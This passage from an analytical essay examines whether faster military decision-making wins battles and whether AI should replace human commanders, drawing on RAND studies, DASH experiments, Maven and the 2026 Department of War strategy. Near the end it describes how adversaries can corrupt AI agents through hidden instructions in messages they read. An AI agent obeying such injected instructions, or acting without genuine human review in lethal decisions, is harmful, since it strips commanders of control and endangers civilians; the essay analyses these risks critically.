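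Some PLA thinkers expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which machines would make combat too fast for human minds to follow. Kania reports that they still expected people to remain planners, administrators and commanders, while intelligent machines did most of the fighting. People would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping the ultimate authority to decide without taking part in each combat decision.

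It is hard to see how both predictions could come true. A person on the loop can stop a machine's action only if they can follow what the machine is doing. If combat has become too fast for that, the commander can only set limits in advance and perhaps halt the whole operation. Those powers could still be valuable, but they are much weaker than the power to prevent a particular mistaken strike.

Kania suggested that the PLA might be less reluctant than the US military to take humans out of the loop, because Chinese authors had so far said little about the legal and ethical limits, but she found no official PLA strategy for AI and no consensus among PLA officers. Later research shows that the discussion continued. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), by the American research organisation CNA, surveyed 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020 by media with links to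 the Chinese state and Communist Party. It concluded that the PLA was now imagining a battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy. Both studies rely on published writing, which is better evidence of what Chinese authors were thinking than of what the PLA has since allowed its machines to do.

Some of the Chinese writing that might alarm an American planner began as a response to American plans. Kania found that PLA writers knew the OODA loop well and often took their terms for human-machine cooperation from American sources. Several of their articles analysed Deep Green, a DARPA project from the mid-2000s that aimed to generate and compare plans for a commander during battle. The similarity between Chinese and American ideas therefore does not show that each country reached them separately.

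### The strategy of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, signed his department's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors, he issued it with two other memoranda and followed them with a speech three days later. The strategy sets up seven projects, of which three concern fighting, two concern intelligence and two give AI tools to the department's staff, including clerks and administrators.

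Agent Network, the project for AI agents in battle management, comes closest to delegating decisions in combat. Its description includes "decision support", which normally implies that a human decides, and "kill chain execution", which could mean anything from drafting an order to firing a weapon. The Department of War does not specify in the memorandum which steps an agent may complete without approval. The word "human" appears only once in the document, in a quotation about "human flourishing". Directive 3000.09, which requires appropriate human judgment, remained in force, although Hegseth told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

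Hegseth wanted the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. The deadline limits what anyone can learn about a model before soldiers use it. A 45-day trial cannot finish in time unless the supplier provides the model early. Frequent replacement also makes it harder to build the kind of trust that Clark and colleagues describe, because officers who have learned one model's faults may find different ones in its successor. But a newer model may also correct serious faults, and slow approval would leave soldiers with the faulty version for longer.

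A new Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth asked officials to remove obstacles in testing, certification, contracting, hiring and data sharing, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". These obstacles may include both pointless paperwork and tests that would reveal a dangerous fault, and the memorandum contains no rule for telling them apart.

Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" is hard to assess because "alignment" has several meanings. AI researchers normally apply the word to an AI system's goals. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth uses the verb in its everyday sense, asking for guidance that "aligns with" his directives. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, Annett writes about alignment with multinational norms and argues that the emphasis on speed tends to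 lower its priority.

The sentences around Hegseth's claim fit two readings. He may have meant that offices need not agree on every detail before a project begins, which is a familiar complaint about bureaucracy. Or he may have meant that the department should use AI agents whose goals may differ from their operators' goals, which would mean accepting a far greater risk, especially in a project that reaches into the kill chain.

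### Two kinds of speed

Many of these texts conflate decision speed with adoption speed, although a force can have one without the other. Decision speed is how quickly a force responds to events in battle, and adoption speed is how quickly it acquires, installs and updates its AI systems.

Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth moves from the speed of adoption to the speed of battle within four sentences. He begins with adoption, saying that military AI will be a race and that "therefore speed wins". He next calls "cycle time and adoption rates" decisive variables, of which only the first could refer to battle. He then makes the comparison with imperfect alignment without saying which speed he means. Finally, he orders officials to measure both "deployment velocity" and "operational cycle-time" for all seven projects. One of these projects automates office work, so even "operational" need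 not refer to combat.

| Passage in the memorandum | Kind of speed |
|---|---|
| The race to integrate military AI | Adoption |
| New models within 30 days of release | Adoption |
| Open Arsenal, a project to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Development and adoption |
| AI agents for battle management | Mainly decision |
| "Operational cycle-time" for all seven projects | Either, depending on the project |
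| Updates "faster than the enemy can adapt" | Adoption, but measured against an opponent |

Other advocates also group different kinds of speed together. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era" and, in the same sentence, promised to match the pace of the American AI industry, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. His main concern seems to have been adoption. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports his view that the department had used too little AI and now needed to introduce it rapidly everywhere. The Mitchell Institute's *Restoring America’s Military Competitiveness* uses the phrase "speed of action" to cover faster kill chains, planning and responses to new equipment needs, all of which it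 credits to mosaic warfare.

In a 2021 talk with Husain for a Pentagon programme, Allen urged American leaders to move quickly through the OODA loop, especially with new technology, according to a summary by NSI, a research company. This use applies the loop to an institution deciding what to buy as well as to a crew deciding when to fire. Allen and Husain also called for organisational changes that would help the United States adopt "safer, more explainable AI systems" (Allen and Husain, 2021, *AI Will Change War*).

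The reasons for responding quickly in combat differ from the reasons for introducing a system quickly. When a missile is four seconds from a ship, a delay of five seconds can be fatal. If the navy spends three more months testing the ship's defensive software before installing it, the software will still respond just as quickly once it is in use. Crews must rely on the older system in the meantime, however, which could be very dangerous if a war begins then. The risk from waiting depends on how likely a war is in those months and how much better the new system would be. The missile's speed affects how much the new system would help, but it does not by itself justify skipping the tests.

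The two kinds of speed do come together in a long war, when each side keeps changing its equipment in response to the other. Clark and colleagues describe such a contest in the Second World War. The Allies hunted German submarines with radar, the Germans fitted submarines with receivers that warned of it, and the Allies then needed new equipment to overcome the receivers. Each improvement stayed useful for a shorter time than the one before. Clark and colleagues argue that the Allies gained an advantage partly because they could introduce changes more widely across their forces. This example is the best support in these texts for Hegseth's aim of updating systems faster than an enemy can adapt.

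But the wartime navies could soon tell from the fighting whether a change had worked. Clark and colleagues note that the United States will have fewer such tests in a long peacetime competition with China and Russia, and will depend more on models and simulations. Hegseth asked for feedback from operators within days. In that time, soldiers on an exercise can report whether a program is quick and easy to use, but may not be able to tell whether a real enemy could deceive it.

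## Does the faster decider win?

A fair test of the first premise would compare two forces that differ only in how quickly they decide, and no war offers such a comparison. The closest measurements come from American exercises in the 1990s and early 2000s in which only some units had digital networks.

### Fighters with and without a data link

In the mid-1990s the US Air Force, at the request of Congress, compared two groups of F-15 fighters. One group had only voice radio, while the other also had Link 16, a data link that shows the positions of other aircraft on a cockpit screen. RAND, an American research organisation, later tried to explain the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005).

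Pilots flew more than 12,000 training sorties in mock fights that ranged from two against two to eight against 16. A radar plane directed the "Blue" F-15s in both groups, and their "Red" opponents had only radios. The table gives the number of Red aircraft lost for each Blue aircraft lost.

| | Radio only | Radio and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

Link 16 multiplied the kill ratio by about 2.6 both by day and by night, partly because people describe aircraft slowly aloud. According to RAND, a speaker can report about three aircraft every ten seconds, and only one person can talk on a channel at a time. The link has room for 128 reports a second. A four-against-four fight with a radar plane involves nine aircraft, so reporting each one once by voice takes about 30 seconds. A fighter at 600 miles per hour covers 1.7 miles in ten seconds, so much of what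 the pilot has heard is useless by the end of the list.

Pilots told RAND that the link gave them more time to fight because they spent less time working out where everyone was. They could make more attacks before running low on fuel. The wingman, who normally guards the leader, could also attack. Pilots could manoeuvre into a good position before their own radar detected the target, or chase a Red fighter towards Blue fighters waiting with their radars off.

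The two groups therefore differed in the quality of their information and in their tactics, as well as in how much time they had. RAND could not separate these effects because nobody had measured how long the pilots took to decide. Its account of the time saved is based on formal interviews with two pilots and conversations with four others. RAND scored "individual decisionmaking" at 0.2 for the radio group and 1.0 for the Link 16 group, but it based the scores on whether pilots knew enough to use the new tactics, not on decisions they had made. The Pentagon's monitor for the study, John Garstka, was one of the originators of network-centric warfare, the idea RAND was testing. His role is a reason to treat RAND's explanation of the Air Force's kill ratios with some care, though not to doubt the ratios themselves.

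The exercise is strong evidence that accurate, quickly shared information wins air fights against an opponent without it, but weaker evidence that faster decisions do. RAND points out that pilots could use the time they gained to consider more options, so a pilot with Link 16 might take just as long over a decision and make a better one. The pilots also made all the decisions themselves, using information that Link 16 passed on.

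### The Stryker brigade

RAND's companion study of the same year comes closer to measuring the speed of command. It examined the US Army's first Stryker brigade, a force of several thousand soldiers with wheeled armoured vehicles and a digital command network, and compared its performance in a training exercise with that of light infantry brigades that lacked the network. The Stryker brigade's commander could make important decisions in a few hours, while the light infantry brigades needed a day or more. The light infantry brigades suffered about ten casualties for each one they inflicted, and the Stryker brigade suffered about one.

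Here the groups differed in much more than decision time. The Stryker brigade had armoured vehicles to carry its infantry, more reconnaissance troops and a different organisation. A light brigade with the same network might also have done better, but this comparison cannot show by how much. Casualty ratios can also mislead, since a brigade can improve its ratio by avoiding a fight it was supposed to win. A National Academies panel that advised on the Army's operational tests of the Stryker raised concerns about ad hoc force ratios and combining unlike measures into one overall number.

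The network also worked less well in the field. Army analysts who studied the brigade in Iraq reported that its command systems overheated and had problems with speed, interoperability and maintenance, according to Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005). When such a network fails, a headquarters that depends on it may be slower than one that never had it.

### When is it worth waiting?

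A simple model can show when a faster decision is a better one. Suppose a commander has two options and at first no idea which is right. Waiting improves the odds, but the chance to act may disappear in the meantime. After a time t:

- the probability of choosing correctly is 1 − 0.5e^(−t/τ)
- the probability that the chance to act still exists is e^(−λt)

τ (tau) is the time it takes for the risk of choosing wrongly to fall from 50% to about 18%, so a larger τ means understanding grows more slowly. λ (lambda) is the rate at which opportunities close, so an opportunity lasts 1/λ on average.

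The commander succeeds only by choosing correctly while the chance still exists, so the probability of success is the product of the two. It peaks when the gain from a little more thought exactly equals the loss from a little more delay:

(0.5/τ)e^(−t/τ) = λ(1 − 0.5e^(−t/τ))

Solving for t gives the best waiting time, τ ln((1+λτ)/(2λτ)), if λτ is below 1. If λτ is 1 or more, the commander should act at once. The table shows the results when τ is two minutes.

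| Average life of the chance | Best waiting time | Probability of choosing correctly | Probability that the chance remains | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 91% | 84% | 77% |
| 4 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 67% | 82% | 54% |
| 2 minutes | 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Deciding quickly helps when the opportunity closes faster than the commander's understanding improves. A commander who guesses immediately succeeds half the time in every row, which is far below the best achievable rate in the first row but equal to it in the last. Waiting too long can do just as much harm. If the opportunity lasts four minutes on average and the commander still waits 3.4 minutes, the choice will be right 91% of the time but too late more than half the time, and the probability of success drops to 39%.

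Better information can mean that a commander should decide later or sooner, depending on how long the chance to act lasts. Suppose a new sensor halves τ to one minute. If the chance lasts two minutes on average, the best waiting time rises from zero to 24 seconds, because the commander now learns enough in a short pause to justify the risk of losing the chance. If it lasts 20 minutes on average, the best waiting time falls from 3.4 minutes to 2.4.

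The model also assumes that a wrong action is no worse than a missed chance. That is roughly true for a ship under attack with interceptors to spare, but not for one whose crew might shoot down an airliner. If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, the best waiting time becomes τ ln((1+λτ)/(λτ)), which is never zero. For the two-minute chance it is 1.4 minutes, even though the chance will have gone by then half the time. So even when events move just as fast, acting at once can stop being the best choice if mistakes are harmful enough.

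In a real conflict, no commander knows τ or λ precisely, and an opponent can change both by deceiving the commander or acting first.

### From seconds to weeks

Missile defence is the clearest case for speed. A ship's crew may have only seconds to intercept a missile, and they can lose the ship if they miss the chance. Radar quickly establishes the missile's speed and course, and the crew can orient themselves in advance.

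Battle planners usually have hours or days to decide, and can misjudge how to use that time. In September 1944 the Allies took about a week to prepare Operation Market Garden, an airborne assault on a series of bridges in the Netherlands. They had good reason to hurry, since the German army was retreating in disorder and would soon recover. But they did little to change the plan in response to reports of German armoured troops near Arnhem, the site of the last bridge. The British division that landed there lost most of its men and failed to hold the bridge. The hurry made it easier to discount the reports, though a slower plan might have failed too, against a stronger defence.

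The 2003 invasion of Iraq is better evidence for the value of tempo. It began on 20 March, and Baghdad fell on 9 April. Garstka told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that the network gave American commanders a picture of their own forces on an unprecedented scale. He admitted that their picture of the enemy was much less clear, partly because it was on a different network. The Iraqi leadership was even worse informed. According to a later US military study of captured documents and interviews with Iraqi officers, Baghdad told a Republican Guard commander in early April that the advance from the south was a deception and the main attack would come from elsewhere. This is close to what Boyd meant by getting inside an opponent's loop.

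It is hard to say how much of the victory was due to faster decisions. The invaders also controlled the air and had far better weapons and training, and Saddam Hussein had misjudged their plans before the war began. The *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, which covers the US Army's V Corps and 3rd Infantry Division in the invasion, drew on interviews and a survey of officers. Such sources show how commanders experienced the campaign, but officers on the winning side can't easily tell which of their advantages won it.

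The same speed did not help with what followed the invasion, and American troops stayed in Iraq until December 2011. Paul Bremer, the American head of the occupation, arrived in Baghdad on 12 May. Within two weeks he had barred senior members of the ruling Ba'ath Party from public employment and formally dissolved the Iraqi army. Many historians and officers believe that these orders helped the insurgency by leaving large numbers of trained men without work or pay. Bremer replied that the army had already gone home. Either way, no rival was about to settle the army's future first, so there was little to gain from deciding so quickly.

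The Cuban missile crisis began on 16 October 1962, when President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Several of his advisers first favoured an air strike, but after six days of secret debate Kennedy announced a naval blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October. That December, Kennedy said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act in the first 24 hours.

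Kennedy's advisers could wait because the Soviets did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, but only for a limited time, as the missiles would soon be ready to fire. Even after the delay, they greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know that those troops already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. The extra days helped mainly by letting Kennedy compare more options, and he chose one that he could later strengthen or abandon.

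Quick local decisions nearly ended the negotiations. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site if a U-2 was shot down, but he held back. Either side could have defended a fast response as good tactics, and an American air strike might have ended the talks a day before they succeeded.

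### Does the loop scale?

These cases support Daniels's doubt that the loop scales up from a duel to a large organisation. He also argues that larger organisations have more vulnerable points, and that emphasising rapid action can then magnify the effects of bad information on strategic decisions.

Suppose a brigade headquarters starts issuing a new plan every 30 minutes, but its battalions need two hours to carry one out. By the time they should have finished the first plan, they have received four more. One battalion may still be following the first plan while another has started on the third. The brigade as a whole may be slower than before, even though its headquarters decides faster.

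Daniels also objects to the assumption that an opponent thinks as we do. A headquarters can only outpace an enemy's decisions if it knows roughly what the enemy is trying to decide. An insurgent group that plans to outlast an occupation by ten years loses little if the occupier's staff plans its raids in an hour. Good timing can matter more than speed, and Daniels warns that a side may go through its own loop so quickly that its actions no longer respond to what the enemy is doing.

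Even if the scaling objection holds, a large organisation might still gain tempo if all its parts became faster together or, as Boyd proposed, if junior leaders could act without waiting for orders.

### Success that hides a wrong picture

A force can also succeed for so long that it stops checking its assumptions. The psychologist Brandt Smith calls this "success-induced orientation collapse" in a 2026 *Small Wars Journal* article of the same name. He imagines a unit with an effective, AI-assisted process for choosing targets. The early strikes succeed, so analysts ask fewer questions. Then the enemy changes its habits. The software keeps producing confident recommendations, and the analysts adjust thresholds and collect more data without asking whether the pattern they are tracking still means anything.

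Smith argues that AI makes this worse in two ways. It leaves less time to question each decision, and its early success in a narrow task persuades commanders to trust it with broader ones. Waiting a little longer before each strike would not necessarily help, because the extra time would go into refining a wrong picture. In the model above, the probability of choosing correctly would no longer rise towards 100% with more time.

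Smith supports the idea with a simple computer simulation, which he describes as illustrative. In it, agents learn a successful strategy and keep using it after their environment changes. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often military units suffer from it or whether faster units suffer more.

In principle, speed could have either effect. Suppose the enemy's change of habits means that 60% of a unit's strikes now hit the wrong target. A unit that strikes ten times a day and reviews its assumptions every ten days will make 60 bad strikes before the review. A unit that strikes twice a day will make 12. But if each unit instead holds a review after its first 20 bad strikes, the faster one will do so in just over three days and the slower one in almost 17. Fast action then exposes the error sooner, at the same cost in mistakes. (These figures are illustrative.)

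The second arrangement works only if the unit can recognise a bad strike. This is fairly easy when an interceptor misses a missile, but much harder when a unit kills someone it believes to be an insurgent and records only that the strike hit the intended building. A unit that counts completed strikes as successes could keep getting faster and more confident while attacks on its own side increase.

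Smith proposes that success should trigger a review. Before a unit increases its speed or gives its software more autonomy, it would write down its current model of the enemy, set out at least one competing model, and look for evidence it has been ignoring. He wants people in the loop mainly to question assumptions, and secondarily to check individual outputs. Such reviews take time, but the unit can hold them between decisions, so they need not delay a response to an incoming missile.

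### What remains of the case for speed

Defenders of tempo can accept most of these objections and still reply that wars consist of engagements, that relative speed matters in each one, and that a sound strategy is little use to a force that loses them all. If two tank crews see each other at the same moment and shoot equally well, the crew that fires first will usually survive. Daniels himself grants that a consistent advantage in acting and reacting faster could be decisive.

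The ability to decide quickly also lets a commander choose how long to spend on a plan. A staff that can produce a plan in one hour can act on an opportunity that lasts for two, or spend five more hours improving the plan if the enemy is slow. A staff that always needs six hours would miss the opportunity. On this view, a force should be able to decide quickly at every level, even if it rarely does so at the highest.

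The argument is persuasive as long as the commander keeps the choice. A force can lose that choice by setting its systems to act automatically, by rewarding staffs for short decision times, or by cutting the number of people who could examine a plan when there is time. The Department of War's order to measure "operational cycle-time" creates this risk, because an officer who waits for good reasons will look worse on that measure than one who decides too quickly.

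## Is the human the slowest step, and can a machine replace it?

Whether the human is the slowest step depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a headquarters needs 54 minutes to analyse its intelligence and identify a target. The commander needs 4 minutes to decide whether to strike, and the strike itself takes 2 minutes. The whole cycle lasts an hour, so removing the commander would shorten it by only about 7%.

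The headquarters then buys software that does the analysis in 1 minute, which cuts the cycle to 7 minutes. The commander still needs 4 minutes but is now the slowest step, and removing the commander would cut the cycle time by 57%. (The figures are illustrative.) Partial automation has created a bottleneck that planners can cite as a reason to automate the rest.

If A, H and E are the original times for analysis, human decision and execution, and software makes the analysis s times faster, then:

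share of the cycle saved by removing the human = H ÷ (A/s + H + E)

As s grows, the share rises towards H ÷ (H + E), which is 67% in this example. The formula is closely related to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the parts of a program that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can run. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Here p is 0.9 and s is 54, so the cycle becomes about 8.6 times faster. Even instant analysis would make it only ten times faster, because the other steps would still take 6 minutes.

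The percentages can mislead, because removing the commander saves the same 4 minutes in both cases. Whether those minutes matter depends on how long the target stays in place. If it stays for half an hour, the software makes the cycle fast enough even with the commander included, and the strike lands with 23 minutes to spare. If it stays for 5 minutes, only the 3-minute cycle without the commander is fast enough. If it leaves after 2 minutes, both cycles are too slow.

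A headquarters may also have too many decisions to make, which is a different problem from having too little time for each. If the software identifies a target every minute, a commander who spends 4 minutes on each can decide on only 15 of the 60 that arrive each hour. Four officers working in parallel could keep up, with humans still making every decision, although each target would still wait 4 minutes for one.

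The formula treats the human's time as fixed, but automation can change it. Officers learn about a target while they analyse it. An officer who receives only the result may need longer to decide, or may decide just as quickly while knowing less, but a clear display could make the decision easier.

### What the experiments have measured

The best public figures come from the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. Software teams get about two weeks to build AI tools for one part of battle management, such as planning an air strike. The Air Force then compares the results with those of military staff. In May 2026 it linked several of these tools in a larger experiment called MASH.

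| Experiment | People without the new tools | With AI tools | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Baseline | About 7 times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some plans would not work |
| DASH-3, 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% of the best tool's plans viable, against 48% of people's |
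| MASH, 2026 | 1 tasking in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 in the same time | No figure released |

In DASH-1, battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the prototypes, according to ExecutiveGov. If the same crews did both, practice may explain part of the gain.

The speed-up in DASH-2 depends on what one counts. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was 400 times faster, counting both the extra plans and the shorter wait, while the wait alone was 120 times shorter. ExecutiveGov reported that Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind the experiments, put the gain at 16-fold. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that the software's errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Air University's *Air Force experiments with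 AI boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that the tools were about as accurate as people.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need five hours per problem. The tools ranked their solutions, and an officer in a hurry would probably look only at the top few.

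DASH-3 is the most impressive result because the best tool was both faster and more accurate than people. But Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the company behind that tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for it. The tool's time of under a minute does not appear to include this work.

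The human participants had an hour to solve problems outside their usual training, working with unclassified substitutes for their normal networks. They often forgot details from the roughly 20 pages of briefing documents, while the best tools retained them. Tired people also face unfamiliar problems in war, so that part of the test was not unrealistic. But none of the tools was ready for operational use. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so people had to introduce problems such as closed airfields by hand.

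The tools in DASH-3 performed only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If each step took 19 minutes, the whole process would last just over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save about 7% of that time.

MASH is a better guide to the effect on a whole process because it linked three steps: working out what could be done about a target, ranking the means available, and building a plan around them. The table's figure for MASH comes from one captain, quoted in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). His team's gain was smaller than the largest gains on single steps, as Amdahl's law would predict if people still had work to do between the steps. But he was comparing his team with its own performance a week earlier, before it had practised. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple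 AI tools* that the data analysis was still under way.

In all these experiments, the tools produced options and people made the final decision. The published results therefore show how much time software can save in planning, but not how much more time a force would save by removing the person who approves the plan.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to find possible targets in sensor data and then passes each one through the chain of command for approval. In another widely cited result, Probasco, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

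A hundredfold reduction in staff does not mean each decision was 100 times faster. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and observed one exercise, but did not publish a timed comparison. The corps achieved its result in exercises, while the earlier cell worked in a war against an enemy who could hide and shoot back. Even if the true reduction were only tenfold, it would free many people for other work, including checking targets more carefully.

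According to Probasco, Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split these decisions and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. With 2,000 people, each would have two hours. Small teams and high output goals can therefore make human judgment look slow even when software has already done most of the analysis.

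In other military processes, the person deciding causes little of the delay. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* examines ammunition supply to Army units and the 72-hour cycle for planning daily air missions. CSET found that the main obstacle to using AI in both cases is access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. If a commander spent an hour approving the air plan, removing that hour would shorten the cycle by about 1.4%.

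### The case for removing the human

The strongest case for removing the human comes from cyber defence. A May 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, argued that a decision cycle can never run faster than the person making the decisions, however quickly AI observes and orients. The essay still supports keeping people in charge of most defence work and treats lethal decisions as much harder to hand over. Its argument applies mainly where an attacker's speed has become decisive.

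The essay's figures come from the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software vulnerability and the first observed attack that exploits it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall below an hour later in 2026 and below a minute by 2028. By these figures, a defender who takes a week to fix a vulnerability may well be too late.

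But human approval may be only a small part of that week. Suppose a company takes two hours to approve a repair and four days to test and install it. Automating the approval would save about 2% of the time. If software cut testing and installation to an hour, the approval would account for two-thirds of the delay, and the case for automating it would be much stronger. A mistake could still do serious damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which administrators could eventually repair. A mistaken lethal strike would be worse because it can't be reversed.

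The essay also argues that human review can be useless. A reviewer who repeats the AI's work gives up most of the time saved, while one who doesn't can catch only obvious mistakes. If the reviewer simply signs off, the review adds delay without adding safety. The essay proposes either slowing or narrowing the system until the review is genuine, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls accordingly.

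This dilemma is overstated, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An officer can compare a proposed target with a list of hospitals in seconds, without repeating the analysis that identified the target. Other errors may be impossible to catch quickly, especially when the officer has no independent information. The author accepts that nobody yet has enough evidence to trust most of the autonomous systems that militaries are fielding or considering.

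Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, go further, arguing in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that human decision-makers will make machine-speed systems worse. The title refers to an episode of the comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two workers wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt goes too fast, they hide the unwrapped chocolates in their clothes and mouths, and the supervisor, seeing none left over, orders the belt to run faster.

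Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to improvise in similar ways. They may approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the software, or change its settings without permission. In the earlier example, an officer who approved targets in groups of four could keep up with 60 an hour, but would have only one minute for each instead of four. Another officer might set the software to handle more cases automatically or to display less information. Because the system's parts depend closely on one another, a small change at one desk could cause failures elsewhere.

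They support this prediction with psychology and remarks attributed to Israeli intelligence officers, but they did not test it in an experiment. It seems plausible, and it identifies a drawback that simply timing the human step would miss. But it assumes that nobody can slow the flow of targets. The enemy sets the pace in a missile attack, but in a planned bombing campaign the attacker can usually limit the number of targets or assign more people to review them.

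### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) takes a different, economic approach to the same bottleneck. It divides decision-making into data, prediction, judgment and action, and matches these to the four steps of the OODA loop. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information, and judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as AI makes prediction cheaper, judgment becomes more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

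Suppose software estimates an 80% chance that a vehicle is a rocket launcher and a 20% chance that it is a civilian lorry. A commander who considers hitting the lorry twice as bad as hitting the launcher is good should strike, because the expected benefit of 0.8 exceeds the expected harm of 0.4. Given the same estimate, a commander who considers hitting the lorry five times as bad should hold fire, because the expected harm rises to 1.0.

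If human judgment is the scarce part of a decision, an army could invest in more and better officers instead of trying to do without them. Goldfarb and Lindsay find that earlier waves of automation put more strain on the steps people still performed, first when machines helped armies move and fire, and later when they helped collect and share data. They expect AI to do the same rather than replace people in every task.

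| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Goals easy to define | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as when a weapon picks the wrong target |
| Goals hard to define | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | People have the advantage, as in strategy |

A commander who can define the goals in advance can make one judgment and have software apply it thousands of times, as a ship's crew does when it sets a gun to fire automatically. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that full automation is possible in such cases, but think such cases are rare in war.

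They developed the argument further in a journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), which stresses that AI also needs good data. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that militaries may have to make their procedures more formal to suit automated systems, and that doing so could create unmanageable administrative work. On this account, automation can lengthen parts of the cycle that are missed by timing only analysis and approval.

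Lindsay repeated the central claim in an article that Georgia Tech (2026) republished in March, after US forces had used Anthropic's AI model Claude with Maven to help choose targets in Iran. He wrote that people have preferences and values about what happens in the world, while AI systems intrinsically do not. People were still choosing the goals when US forces used Claude, so its use does not refute him, but it shows how quickly software has spread into the work surrounding those choices.

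Newer models weaken part of the argument. In DASH-3, the tools received the commander's intent in writing, along with data on weapons. A model that can apply such guidance to cases nobody listed beforehand lets a commander delegate judgments that older software could not have handled. In effect, the model predicts what the commander would want. An army could test those predictions if the commander had already made hundreds of similar choices, but it could not test them for a first decision about whether to risk a wider war.

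### Can a machine orient in a new situation?

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) doubts that AI can reliably help people understand the strategic environment, let alone replace them. He builds on Boyd's view that orientation shapes all the other steps in the loop. Machine learning finds patterns in existing data, but an opponent in war reacts and can do something the data does not contain. Johnson also argues that limiting AI to the tactical level would not contain the danger, because small actions can have strategic effects.

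Results from 2025 and 2026 count against the general claim that machines cannot cope with anything new. The DASH-3 scenarios were unfamiliar to both the software and the people, and the best tool did far better than the people. The Cipher Brief also cites an early 2026 Anthropic report that Claude had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, many of which experts had missed for decades. Anthropic says its later model, Mythos Preview, can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities with little or no human help.

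These successes came on problems with clear answers, which strategy lacks. A programmer can quickly test whether an attack on a piece of software works, and DASH-3 gave the tools a fixed set of weapons and problems. A government that misreads an enemy's intentions may not discover its mistake for months. Good performance on problems with clear answers is therefore weak evidence of good strategic judgment. People can lack that judgment too, as Iraq's leaders did when they badly misread the American invasion in 2003.

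In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says that the Air Force's experiments are turning to ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. Such tests would be more relevant to Johnson's argument but harder to score. If experts disagree about the best plan, a figure like 97% may mean only that a tool agrees with the people who marked it.

An enemy can also mislead a system by manipulating what it observes. During the Vietnam War, the US Igloo White system fed intelligence into a central computer to direct air strikes on supply routes, and Vietnamese decoys often misled it, according to Georgia Tech. In 2025 the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argued that AI agents are vulnerable at every stage of the OODA loop because they act on web pages, messages and other material that an adversary can corrupt. Language models cannot reliably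 separate the information they should use from instructions hidden inside it, so a hostile message could change an agent's actions as well as its assessment of the situation.

Running the loop faster does not solve this problem and gives people less time to notice that something is wrong. Adding a commander who sees only the agent's summary does not help much either, because the summary may reflect the same corrupted information. In the opening example, the commander would best use the 4 minutes to check the target against a source the software had not used.

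## Why would one side's speed make its rival delegate?

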